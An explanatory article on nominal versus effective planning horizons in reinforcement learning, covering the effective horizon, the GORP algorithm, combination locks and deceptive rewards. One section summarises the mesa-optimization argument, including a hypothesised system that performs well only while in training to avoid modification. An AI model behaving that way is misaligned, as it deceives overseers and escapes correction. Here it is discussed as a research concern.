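# Nominal and effective planning horizons in reinforcement learning

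## What a planning horizon is and why long tasks seem to need search

A planning horizon is how far into the future a decision-maker works out the consequences of its choices. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, "horizon" can mean several different distances, and these can differ greatly within a single task. A task may run for thousands of steps, its nominal horizon, but an agent may still solve it by comparing its options only a few steps ahead, if it can roughly estimate what comes after. How common such tasks are affects whether we should expect a system trained on long tasks to need to search through possible futures before it acts.

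### A corridor with four cells

Researchers usually model a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a (possibly random) rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the nominal horizon, T.

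A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and a charger in cell 3. At each step it can move left or right, so there are two actions (A = 2). A move into a wall leaves it where it was. The episode lasts four steps (T = 4), and every step that ends at the charger earns a reward of 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The best policy always moves right. The robot then reaches the charger on the third step and stays there on the fourth, for a return of 2.

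The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. Suppose that policy is random, picking every available action with equal probability. If the robot opens by moving right, eight equally likely continuations remain. One of them (right, right, right) earns 2, another (right, right, left) earns 1, and the other six earn nothing, so the value of opening right is 3/8. Opening left wastes a step, after which only one of the eight continuations earns anything, and the value is 1/8. Random play does poorly, but its Q-values rank the two moves correctly, both at the opening and at every later step on the way to the charger. A robot that always took the action with the higher random-policy value would therefore play perfectly.

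A robot that does not know these numbers can estimate them with rollouts. A rollout continues the episode to its end under a fixed policy and records the return. The average over many rollouts approaches the true value. (The word comes from backgammon, where one can judge a position by playing it out many times with random dice.) One rollout per action is too few in the corridor, because both returns are zero about two times in three. The number of rollouts the robot needs depends on the gap between the values of the best and next-best actions, here 1/4, and on how much the returns vary.

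With lookahead, the robot instead lists every sequence of k actions and compares where they lead. If it has no estimate of what happens after those k steps, it has to search to depth 3, because no shorter sequence reaches the charger. If it uses random rollouts to estimate the rest of the episode, depth 1 is enough.

Finally, value iteration updates all the states at once. It starts with an estimate for each cell, such as zero, and in repeated sweeps replaces it with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated next-cell value that any action gives. The first sweep gives cells 2 and 3 a value of 1. The second raises the value of cell 1 above zero, the third does the same for cell 0, and the fourth gives cell 0 its correct value of 2. The starting estimates could also be the random policy's values, which in this corridor are already enough to choose the right actions before any sweep.

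### Why length suggests search

With $A$ actions and $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ possible action sequences. The corridor has 16. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, have $3^{50}$, or roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$. Anything that does well among so many possibilities seems to need a clever way of searching them.

In the worst case, the experience needed does grow exponentially with the horizon. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any learning algorithm there is some deterministic task on which it needs about $T A^T / 2$ steps of experience to have an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The proof uses a task in which exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. Each failed attempt rules out only the sequence tried, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them.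 For those 50 steps of Freeway, the formula gives about $10^{25}$ steps of experience, but PPO and DQN, two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, each solve the task in under 1.5 million.

The corridor shows why the number of action sequences can greatly overstate how much search a task needs. With the same four cells but a 50-step episode, there are $2^{50}$ sequences, over $10^{15}$, and the best return is 48. The random-policy values of moving right first and moving left first are about 11.75 and 11.25, so the gap has grown from 1/4 to 1/2. Lengthening the episode further barely changes it. Depth 1 is still enough, though the robot needs more rollouts because each one adds up more steps and is therefore noisier. The number it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode.

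If we move the charger to cell 50 of a longer corridor and keep the 50 steps, the number of sequences stays the same, but only one of them reaches the charger, and random play will almost never find it. So we can't tell from T or $A^T$ whether a shallow learner can solve a task.

A second reason for caution is that the worst-case result measures only the experience an agent needs to learn what to do. It doesn't measure the computation needed to act afterwards. Once training has produced the policy "always go right", the robot can walk the longer corridor without comparing any alternatives.

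### The argument from demanding tasks to internal search

The best-known case for expecting trained systems to search is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition depends on a system's mechanism rather than its behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in the bottle. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. A network carries out internal search if it compares possible plans as part of its own computation when it acts.

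Their argument starts from the hypothesis that a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimisation, which they count in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of policies. Training can do that work in advance by tuning heuristics, or the trained system can do it when it acts. They offer a toy model of the trade-off. Suppose a task comes in N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Producing a system that can apply x bits of its own at runtime costs f(x), and training spreads whatever remains over the N instances. The best x is then

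$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

Each additional bit of runtime search adds one bit to every instance and subtracts only f′(x)/N from the tuning, so more search is a net gain as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. The more varied the task, the more it favors search.

A second argument, from compression, is that training tends to favour simple policies, and "search for a good move" can be a much shorter description than a list of good moves for every position. The main examples of games where search helps are chess and Go, while a few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe.

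The formula contains N but not the episode length, T. Length is also not among the task features that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, which are the task's diversity, the compressibility of a good policy, how narrowly the designers restrict the task and whether it involves modelling humans. They come closest to it in their example of a "sufficiently long and complicated" maze, where a general path-finding program is shorter than a list of all the turns. Even there, much of the program's advantage comes from the maze being complicated, since the route through a straight corridor of 5,000 cells is as easy to write down as the route through a corridor of four cells.

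Long tasks may well tend to be diverse, since in a branching environment such as chess, every extra step multiplies the situations an agent can end up in. But this is a further assumption about particular tasks, and one would have to check it case by case. Some of the pressures Hubinger and colleagues describe also discourage search. They expect a model to rely mostly on tuned heuristics when developers use far more computation to train it than to run it, as they did with many models of the time, and a penalty on running time should discourage search further.

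Whether a system searches matters mainly because a searching system has an objective of its own, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nothing in training would distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate competently to the wrong place. The case that worries them most is a system that understands it is in training and performs well only until the threat of modification has passed. These concerns rest on an assumption, flagged in a footnote, that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives. They consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

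### Five quantities that go by the name of horizon

Part of the confusion comes from the word "horizon". At least four quantities are called a horizon or treated as part of one, and discounting adds a fifth. The last column gives their values in the four-cell corridor with a 50-step episode.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal horizon, T | Steps in an episode | 50 |
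| Lookahead depth, k | Steps over which the agent compares all action sequences before it estimates the rest | 1 with random rollouts, 3 without any estimate |
| Rollouts needed | Samples per action sequence that it takes to rank the actions correctly | Depends on a gap of 1/2 and the noise in the returns |
| Backup distance | Steps over which training has to pass value estimates back, from a reward to the decision that led to it | 3 |
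| Discount horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Rough span over which future reward still counts | 100 if γ = 0.99 |

Only the nominal horizon can be determined from the task alone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, uses "horizon" in this sense, to mean the number of sequential decisions or actions a task requires. It distinguishes this from the amount of text a model can attend to at once, from a system's long-term memory, and from the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take people.

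Lookahead depth and backup distance are different quantities, although both seem to measure how far away the reward is. Suppose the robot received all its reward at the end of the episode. Every rollout would still return the same total, so depth 1 would still be enough. But a learner that passes values back one step at a time would now have to carry them across all 50 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues make the point about lookahead with a similar task, in which delaying all the rewards to the end doesn't change the required depth.

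Unlike the other quantities on the list, the number of rollouts counts samples rather than steps. It belongs there because depth and sampling can substitute for each other. An agent may be able to look one step further and use fewer rollouts, or the reverse. The effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues combines the two into one number.

The return is commonly defined so that a reward n steps later counts only $\gamma^n$ as much, for some γ below 1. A steady reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which people read as a number of steps and call the discount horizon. The weight falls gradually, so with γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100 steps, a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its weight. The discount horizon describes what the learner is trying to maximise and doesn't determine how far ahead it looks when it acts.

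### Search in training and search at decision time

An agent can compare possible futures either when it has to act or beforehand. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes decision-time planning as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state. The agent runs a model of the environment forward from that state, picks an action, usually discards the computation, and starts again at the next state. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve a stored table or network of values for many states, well before the agent reaches them. The agent then acts by looking up the stored values.

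Richard Sutton's algorithm Dyna-Q is the classic background planner. In a standard demonstration on a maze with 47 states, a learner that used only real experience took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, while one that also made 50 simulated updates after each real step took about three. The simulation can stop once the values are right. By contrast, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of the environment, among decision-time planners, and notes that one can frame decision-time planning as a search problem.

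Decision-time planners also differ in how much they search. Alver and Precup place planners that only run rollouts from the current state at one extreme and planners that search exhaustively for the optimal values at the other. Running only rollouts amounts to a single round of improvement on the rollout policy. Most modern planners search some way ahead and then use rollouts or stored values. In the corridor, a single round of improvement on random play already gives the optimal policy. The robot could compute that improvement afresh at every step, or compute it once in training and store the result.

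Planning at decision time has advantages. In backgammon, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon made better moves when it searched deeper, though it took longer to choose them. Alver and Precup conclude that modern decision-time planners can match or beat background planners, partly because they can keep improving the policy at test time. So the fact that a system performs better with search does not by itself show that the task requires search.

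Programs such as MuZero and TD-Gammon search because their designers programmed them to. It is harder to tell whether a network trained without any planning component searches. It might be choosing actions from stored values, or it might have learned to do something like a tree search internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates planning in an agent of this kind, using a working definition that includes decision-time planning and deliberately excludes background planning.

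You can't tell which of these to expect from how hard a task is to learn. The corridor with its charger in cell 50 is almost impossible to learn by random trial and error, yet a trained agent can walk it without any search. When an agent faces a new maze every time, each maze may be easy to solve by searching, but no stored route will help. How much search must a trained system do internally to complete long tasks?

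## How the effective horizon is defined and calculated

Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple learning algorithm to define the effective horizon, their combined measure of lookahead depth and rollouts. The algorithm's central step comes from game-playing programs of the 1990s.

### Judging moves by random play

Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004), in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, trace the idea of evaluating positions by random play to a model that Abramson tried in 1990 on 6×6 Othello. Brügmann (1993), in *Monte Carlo Go*, described the first Go program of this kind. An unfinished Go position is very hard to score, but a finished one only requires counting. His program therefore played each position to the end many times with largely random moves and chose the move that did best on average. In an example from IEEE Spectrum (2014), random play wins 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move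 B, so such a program plays A. With no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, Brügmann's program reached about 25 kyu on a small board, a beginner's rank. The method's main drawback, he noted, is that the error in an average of n games shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many games.

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, applied the method to backgammon and allowed any "base player" to make the moves in the rollouts. They measured the points each player lost per move through its choices. A base player that moved at random lost 0.330 on its own and 0.131 when it chose by rollouts, but a simple neural network that they put at about the level of a human beginner lost only 0.067 without rollouts. So one round of improvement on random play still produces a weak backgammon player, although more rollouts would probably have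 lowered the 0.131 somewhat. Rollouts reduced the loss of their strongest simple network from 0.029 to 0.0075.

A typical backgammon position offers about 20 legal moves, and their values often differ by only about 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that telling such moves apart takes 10,000 or more rollouts per move, as the square-root rule predicts when a single game is worth a point or more. To save time, their program dropped moves that were very unlikely to be the best and moves so close to the best that the choice between them hardly mattered.

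### The GORP algorithm

These programs ran their rollouts at the moment of choosing a move. Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, uses the same step to learn a whole task by trial and error. It has two settings, the lookahead depth k and the number of rollouts m, and it assumes a deterministic task that always starts in the same state. It works as follows:

1. Begin at step i = 1 with an empty list of chosen actions.
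2. Write down all $A^k$ sequences of k actions.
3. For each sequence, run m episodes. Each episode replays the actions already on the list, then plays the sequence, then acts at random until the episode ends.
4. Average the reward from step i onwards over those m episodes. This is the estimated value of the sequence.
5. Take the sequence with the highest average, add its first action to the list and throw the rest away.
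6. Go on to step i + 1, and stop when the list holds T actions.

Because the task is deterministic, replaying the list always returns the agent to the same state. GORP can therefore evaluate a state in the middle of the task by restarting the episode, without a simulator that can start from arbitrary positions. The m rollouts still differ because the random actions at the end differ.

The four-cell corridor from earlier, with its charger in cell 3 and four steps to an episode, can illustrate the calculation with k = 1 and m = 2. At the first step, the robot runs two episodes that start with a move right and two that start with a move left. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it chooses to move right about 63% of the time. From cell 1, no episode that continues with a move left can reach the charger in time, so the robot chooses wrongly only if both of its rollouts to the right miss the charger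 and the coin toss then picks left, which has a probability of 1/8. It can't choose wrongly in the last two steps. Overall, it finds the best policy about 55% of the time. With a single rollout per action, it would do so 43% of the time.

GORP returns a fixed list of T actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls this an open-loop sequence, meaning that the agent doesn't need to observe anything while carrying it out. All of the lookahead takes place during learning. Afterwards, the agent just reads off the next action, whether GORP needed k = 1 or k = 20. The effective horizon therefore measures how hard it is to find good actions, and a large value doesn't imply that a trained agent has to search when it acts.

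### When greedy choices are optimal

For GORP to work, the values that it estimates have to rank the actions correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues state this condition in terms of value iteration. Write $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and $R_t(s,a)$ for the reward. One step of value iteration turns a Q-function $Q$ into

$$Q'_t(s,a) = R_t(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q_{t+1}\big(f(s,a),\,a'\big).$$

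Let $Q^1$ be the Q-function of the random policy, $Q^2$ the result of applying this step once, $Q^3$ the result of applying it twice, and so on. A task is k-QVI-solvable (QVI stands for Q-value iteration) if every policy that always takes an action with the highest $Q^k$ value is optimal. Computing $Q^k$ from $Q^1$ takes k − 1 steps of value iteration. In a 1-QVI-solvable task, like the corridor, it is therefore optimal to always take an action with the highest Q-value under the random policy.

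Each step of value iteration replaces one random action with the best available one. In a deterministic task, $Q^k(s,a)$ is therefore the value of taking action a, then the best possible k − 1 further actions, and then acting at random. GORP estimates this same quantity when it tries every action sequence of length k and keeps the best. If m is large enough, GORP with that k will find an optimal policy for any k-QVI-solvable task.

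Every task is k-QVI-solvable for some k. When k = T, the sequences fill the whole episode and no actions are chosen at random, so GORP tries every possible action sequence, using one episode for each. The interesting cases are tasks that are solvable with a much smaller k.

The rollout policy need not be random. If another policy continues the episodes, its Q-function replaces $Q^1$, and the same task may become solvable at a different depth. Solvability at a given depth therefore depends on both the task and the rollout policy. This fits the backgammon results, where the same procedure did much better with better base players.

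### From depth and rollouts to one number

How large m has to be depends mostly on the gap, which is the difference in $Q^k$ between the best action and the next best:

$$\Delta^k_t(s) = \max_a Q^k_t(s,a) \;-\; \max_{a' \text{ not among the best}} Q^k_t(s,a').$$

If several actions tie for best, the gap is the difference between their value and the highest value among the remaining actions. At the start of the four-step corridor, the values are 3/8 and 1/8, so the gap is 1/4.

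Laidlaw and colleagues write $m_k$ for the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP, at depth k, has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. If no number is enough, $m_k$ is infinite. The effective horizon is then

$$H = \min_k H_k, \qquad H_k = k + \log_A m_k .$$

The logarithm converts rollouts into steps of lookahead. Looking one step further multiplies the number of sequences by A, which increases the total sampling as much as multiplying the rollouts by A, so either change adds 1 to the result. With three actions, 729 rollouts count as six steps, because $3^6 = 729$. Taking the minimum over k gives the combination of lookahead and rollouts that needs the least sampling. Searching deeper reduces the total only if each extra step cuts the required number of rollouts by more than a factor of A.

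GORP's total cost follows from counting. It makes T decisions. For each one it tries $A^k$ sequences with m episodes apiece, and every episode lasts T steps, which gives

$$T \cdot A^k \cdot m \cdot T \;=\; T^2 A^{k+\log_A m}.$$

With the best choice of k and m, this is $T^2 A^H$. For trying whole action sequences one after another, it is about $T A^T/2$ in the worst case. H replaces T in the exponent, which is why it is called a horizon. H can never be larger than T, since GORP could always use k = T with one rollout.

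In the four-step corridor, two rollouts are enough at depth 1, so H = 1 + log₂ 2 = 2 and GORP needs 16 × 4 = 64 steps of experience. Trying half of the 16 possible sequences would take only 32 steps. GORP is the worse method for a task this small because of the extra factor of T, but it becomes the better one once T is well above H.

Comparing H between tasks requires care because the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. A thousand rollouts add about 10 to H if there are two actions and about 2.4 if there are 18, as in many Atari games. $A^H$ has the same meaning in every task: the number of episodes that GORP uses for each decision.

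### The bound from the gap

The definition doesn't say how to find $m_k$ short of running GORP many times. For tasks that are k-QVI-solvable and have no negative rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$H_k \;\le\; k \;+\; \max_{t,\,s,\,a}\, \log_A \frac{Q^k_t(s,a)\, V^*_t(s)}{\Delta^k_t(s)^2} \;+\; \log_A\!\big(6 \ln (2TA^k)\big).$$

The first term is the lookahead depth. The second covers the rollouts needed to tell the best action from the rest. Its denominator comes from Brügmann's square-root rule, by which the number of samples needed to resolve a difference of Δ between averages is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Its numerator is a bound on the variance of the rollouts. $V^*_t(s)$ is the most reward that any policy can still collect from state s, so each rollout returns between 0 and $V^*$, and rollouts with an average return of Q have a variance of at most $Q \times V^*$. Multiplying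 all the rewards by ten would multiply both the numerator and the denominator by a hundred, so the units of reward don't matter.

The maximum is over the states that an optimal policy visits. GORP stays in those states as long as it makes no mistake, and the other states don't affect whether it succeeds. The hardest state that an optimal policy visits sets the bound for the entire task.

The last term accounts for GORP having to get every decision right. For an even chance of success over T decisions, the proof limits each decision's failure probability to 1/(2T) and divides that probability among the $A^k$ action sequences. The required number of rollouts grows only with the logarithm of $2TA^k$, and the formula then takes another logarithm, so the term stays small. For 50 steps and three actions at k = 1, it is about 3.2.

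In the 50-step version of the corridor, the robot's first decision is the hardest. The best remaining return is 48, the value of moving right is about 11.75 and the gap is 1/2. The second term is log₂(11.75 × 48 / 0.25), or about 11.1, and the third is about 5. This gives a bound of H ≤ 17.1, or at most about 72,000 rollouts per action. That is far too high, since a rough calculation from the actual spread of the returns suggests that about a hundred rollouts per action would be enough, which puts H below 8.

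Laidlaw and colleagues also found the formula very loose on real benchmarks. They say this is because GORP may almost never reach the hardest state on the optimal paths, and because the inequalities in the proof are loose when m is small. They therefore measure the effective horizon numerically. For a given k and m, a program works backwards from the last step to bound the probability that GORP makes a mistake anywhere. A binary search then finds the smallest m for which this probability is below one half. In a small empty room where an agent has to walk to a green square, a simple formula gives H ≤ 8.52, or nearly 4,000 rollouts per action, while the numerical method gives H < 1.64, or two rollouts per action.

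### Dense rewards, delayed rewards and Freeway

Imagine a task with one correct action at every step. Each correct action earns 1, and a single wrong one ends all further reward. Under random play the correct first action is worth 1 + 1/A + 1/A² + …, which is at most 2, and any other action is worth nothing. The gap is at least 1 and the best possible return is T. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the bound becomes

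$$H \lesssim 1 + \log_A T .$$

With two actions, the full formula gives 10.6 for a task of 50 steps and 14.5 for one of 500. Even these figures overstate the difficulty, because a rollout that starts with the correct action always returns at least 1 and one that starts with a wrong action always returns 0. One rollout per action is therefore enough to identify the correct action, so H is exactly 1 regardless of the task's length.

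Delaying all rewards until the end of the episode, as in the corridor with delayed rewards, doesn't change the total return of any rollout. The Q-values, the gap and H therefore stay the same, although a planner that ignores everything beyond the sequences it compares would now need T steps of lookahead. GORP depends on a good first action still affecting the total after a long stretch of random play, and here it does, because the reward for the first correct action arrives at the end whatever the agent does afterwards.

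The Atari game Freeway is a more realistic example. The player has to get a chicken across a busy road, and there are three actions. Laidlaw and colleagues let each action last for 30 frames, so the first 50 steps amount to about 25 seconds of play. This task is 1-QVI-solvable. The hardest decision comes at step 10, and putting the values there into the formula gives H ≤ 10.2. GORP's cost is then at most

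$$T^2 A^H = 50^2 \times 3^{10.2} \approx 1.8 \times 10^8$$

steps of experience. The worst-case figure from earlier, about 10²⁵, is larger by a factor of roughly 10¹⁷. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so the bound is still more than a hundred times too high as a prediction of what they do. The numerical method lowers it to H ≤ 8.1, or about 18 million steps. That is off by a factor of 12 or more, but it is at least in the right region.

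### Why depth 1 can still be expensive

A 1-QVI-solvable task can still be hard, because k is only one part of H. If a single sequence of actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing, the task is 1-QVI-solvable, because under random play the correct first action has a tiny positive value and every other action has a value of exactly zero. But a random continuation finds the reward only once in $A^{T-1}$ attempts, so the number of rollouts needed raises H to about T, even though k is 1.

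The same holds for any task in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that all such tasks are 1-QVI-solvable. Random play has some chance of reaching the goal after any action that leaves it within reach, and no chance after one that doesn't. Let p be the smallest of these chances. Then

$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p}.$$

One successful rollout is enough to prove that an action is good, so the number of rollouts needed grows with 1/p, whereas distinguishing two similar values would take a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. But p can be very small. One benchmark maze, with nine actions and 100 steps, has k = 1 and a bound on H of 40.3, which corresponds to about 3 × 10³⁷ rollouts for each action. No learner will ever collect that many, even though k = 1 means that the maze needs only one step of lookahead.

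### How closely H is tied to GORP

Since the definition refers to one particular algorithm, a large H might simply mean that GORP is a poor one. But no algorithm can do much better than GORP on every task. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm, and any T, A and H, there is a task with an effective horizon of at most H on which that algorithm needs at least

$$T \left\lfloor \frac{T}{H} \right\rfloor \left( \left\lceil \frac{A^H}{2} \right\rceil - 1 \right)$$

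steps of experience. The task pays a reward after every H correct actions in a row. Each block of H steps is then a small lock of its own, and opening one gives no clue to the next. GORP's cost is within a factor of about 2H of this minimum. Which task is this hard depends on the algorithm, though, and a learner may still do much better than GORP on other tasks with the same H.

The paper also describes two variants of GORP that are closer to the algorithms people use. One adjusts its action probabilities using an estimated gradient, as PPO does, and the other fits a Q-function to the data by least squares, roughly as DQN does. With random exploration, the first needs at most twice as many steps as the gap-based bound gives for GORP at depth 1. The second needs at most about four times the bound at any depth k. Unlike PPO and DQN, both variants still finish learning what to do at one time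 step before moving on to the next.

### Limits of the definition

The theory covers deterministic tasks with a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, there would be no list of $A^k$ sequences to try. In a random task, the same actions can lead to different states, so GORP can't return to a state to evaluate it again, and a fixed list of actions is no longer a sensible policy. Laidlaw and colleagues defend the restriction to deterministic tasks by pointing out that many standard benchmarks are nearly deterministic. The usual Atari games, for instance, are random only in their starting state, which is one of 30. The follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues extends the definition to random tasks.

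Under the definition of H, only optimal play is a success. If two actions at some point on the optimal path differ only slightly in value, H may be very large, even though choosing the worse one would barely reduce the return. Tesauro and Galperin's program avoided the computation needed to separate such moves by treating them as equivalent. Calculating H also requires a complete table of the task's states, transitions and rewards, which is unavailable for most tasks of practical interest.

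H does not account for generalisation, which is probably its most important limitation for modern systems. GORP learns each time step separately, so what it learns at step 5 does not help it at step 25. For the first 30 steps of the Atari game Pong, about 15 seconds of play, the effective horizon implies that roughly 5 billion steps of experience are needed. GORP needed over 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the neural networks learn how to hit the ball once and then reuse the skill in every later round, whereas GORP has to relearn it each time the ball comes back.

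## Tasks that defeat short lookahead

Lookahead with random rollouts can fail even when the agent has a perfect simulator. In a combination lock, the correct action has the highest average return under random play, but random play reaches the reward so rarely that the agent would need an impractical number of rollouts to detect the difference. When the reward is deceptive, a wrong action has the highest average return under random play, so more rollouts make the agent more likely to choose it.

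### The combination lock

A combination lock is a task that rewards only one long sequence of actions and gives nothing for partial progress. Suppose there are three actions to choose from at each of ten steps (A = 3, T = 10). Only one of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0.

At depth 1, the agent tries each first action and then acts at random. After the right first action, it still has to guess nine more, so a rollout succeeds on average once in 3⁹ = 19,683 tries. GORP, the learning algorithm used to define the effective horizon, needs about 9,800 rollouts per action for an even chance of finding the whole combination. It needs fewer than 19,683 because it sometimes guesses correctly even when every rollout has failed. The effective horizon is therefore 1 + log₃ 9,800, or about 9.4.

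Looking further ahead doesn't help. At depth 5 there are 243 sequences, and a rollout after the right one has a 1 in 243 chance of succeeding, so about 120 rollouts per sequence are enough. GORP still runs about 29,000 episodes for each decision, because every extra step of lookahead triples the number of sequences and cuts the rollouts per sequence to about a third. At depth 10 the agent tries all 59,049 sequences once. At every depth, the lookahead plus the base-3 logarithm of the rollouts per sequence is between 9 and 10, so the effective horizon is close to the full length of the task. If each correct action earned its own reward, as in the earlier dense-reward example, the effective horizon would be 1.

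Adding a little randomness to an otherwise greedy learner doesn't help much either. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that this kind of exploration has a useful guarantee when each choice stands alone. But on a combination lock, its losses grow exponentially with the length of the episode, because the learner has to guess all the actions correctly in the same episode.

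### What directed exploration achieves

Two locks can have the same effective horizon but differ enormously in difficulty for a learner that remembers where it has been. If every sequence of actions leads to a new state, memory helps little and the exponential worst case from earlier applies. But if the agent can see its position in the combination, and a wrong action leads to a dead end it can recognise, it can replay the part it knows and try a new action at the furthest position it has reached. With three actions and ten positions, it makes at most two mistakes at each position, so it opens the lock within 21 episodes.

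Laidlaw and colleagues cite a general bound for R-MAX, a classic algorithm that explores in this deliberate way. In a deterministic task with S states, R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps. The lock with visible positions has eleven states, counting the dead end, so the bound is 330 steps. In the version where every sequence leads to a new state, S is exponential in T, and the bound is too large to be useful.

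A small change can make such tasks tractable, a finding that goes back at least to Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier work had concluded that learning to reach a goal from scratch often took exponential time, but they showed that a simple change to the task's representation or the learner's initialisation avoids this. In one version, the agent loses 1 for every step and starts with all its Q-values at zero. Any action it has tried then looks worse than one it hasn't, so simply choosing the highest value pushes it towards untried actions.

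*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) compares this learner with ones that build a map and plan on it. With n states, the simple learner needs at most on the order of n³ steps to reach the goal. No method that starts without knowing the actions' effects has a better worst-case order over all state spaces. The paper's hard example is a chain in which the agent may try every action leading backwards before it finds the one leading forwards, which can take (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 220 for eleven states. A map helps in some state spaces, and in one of the paper's examples it reduces the number of steps from order n³ to order n². But the simple learner has no map and never looks ahead. It compares a few stored numbers at its current state, so even *discovering* a long sequence of actions doesn't have to involve searching over possible futures.

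Deep Sea is a modern standard example. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues use it to compare exploration methods in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid, and at each step it moves down a row and either left or right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and the agent reaches a chest in the bottom right corner only if it always goes right. The chest holds either a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The agent doesn't know which the chest holds, or which of its two actions moves it right in any given cell.

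Random play takes 2^N episodes on average to reach the chest, or about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. An optimistic agent, which assumes there is treasure until it sees otherwise, needs at most N episodes, because it learns the correct button in at least one more cell each time. An agent that draws a plausible guess about the chest before each episode and acts on it needs about 2N. This success is partly due to the agent already knowing everything except the buttons and the contents of the chest. An agent that values new information only when it arrives on the next step does badly. Once it knows the buttons in the first cell, it expects going right to bring a penalty and no immediate information, so it stops trying.

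Later versions of the lock add more obstacles. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) tested neural-network learners on a pair of locks with ten actions per step, nine of which lead to a dead end. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. Every correct step carries a small penalty, while entering the dead end carries none. The paper reports how often each method found the better reward in 20 runs.

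| Method | Length 2 | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO learned to go straight to the dead end. PPO with a novelty bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar states, usually reached the end of one lock and stayed with it without trying the other. PC-PG keeps its earlier policies and rewards the agent for reaching states those policies haven't visited, so the agent still explores the second lock.

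Other variants test whether a learner can cope with noise or use prior experience. The lock in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) flips the effect of an action 10% of the time and adds meaningless bits to the agent's observations. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses a lock on which the best policy in a simulator takes the wrong action in reality, so copying that policy is useless. Policies that had learned to explore in the simulator did transfer and quickly led to the real solution.

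### Rewards that mislead

A deceptive reward makes the wrong action seem better unless the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode. A risky action leads to a reward of 1, but only if the agent then makes five correct choices in a row, each between two options. The best plan is to take the risky action and choose correctly.

Random play makes all five choices correctly once in 32 tries, so the risky action is worth 1/32, or about 0.03, under random play. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore takes the 0.1. In a lock, enough rollouts would reveal the right action, but here more rollouts only bring the estimate closer to 0.03, which is below 0.1.

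Deeper lookahead helps. With k = 2, the agent plans the risky action and the first choice after it, leaving four choices to chance, and the value rises to 1/16. With k = 3, the value is 1/8, which is more than 0.1, so the agent chooses correctly even though it has compared options for only the first three of the plan's six decisions. Its later choices are also correct, because the bait is gone and each correct choice has a higher value than the wrong one.

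How much lookahead this saves depends on the size of the bait. In a chain of T such decisions, looking k steps ahead leaves T − k decisions to chance, so the risky action is worth 2^−(T−k). For that to exceed a bait of 0.1, the agent can leave at most three decisions to chance. A chain of 20 decisions therefore requires k = 17, and each decision added to the chain requires one more step of lookahead.

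If a better rollout policy continues the episode and gets each choice right 90% of the time, the risky action in the 20-step chain is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so one step of lookahead is enough.

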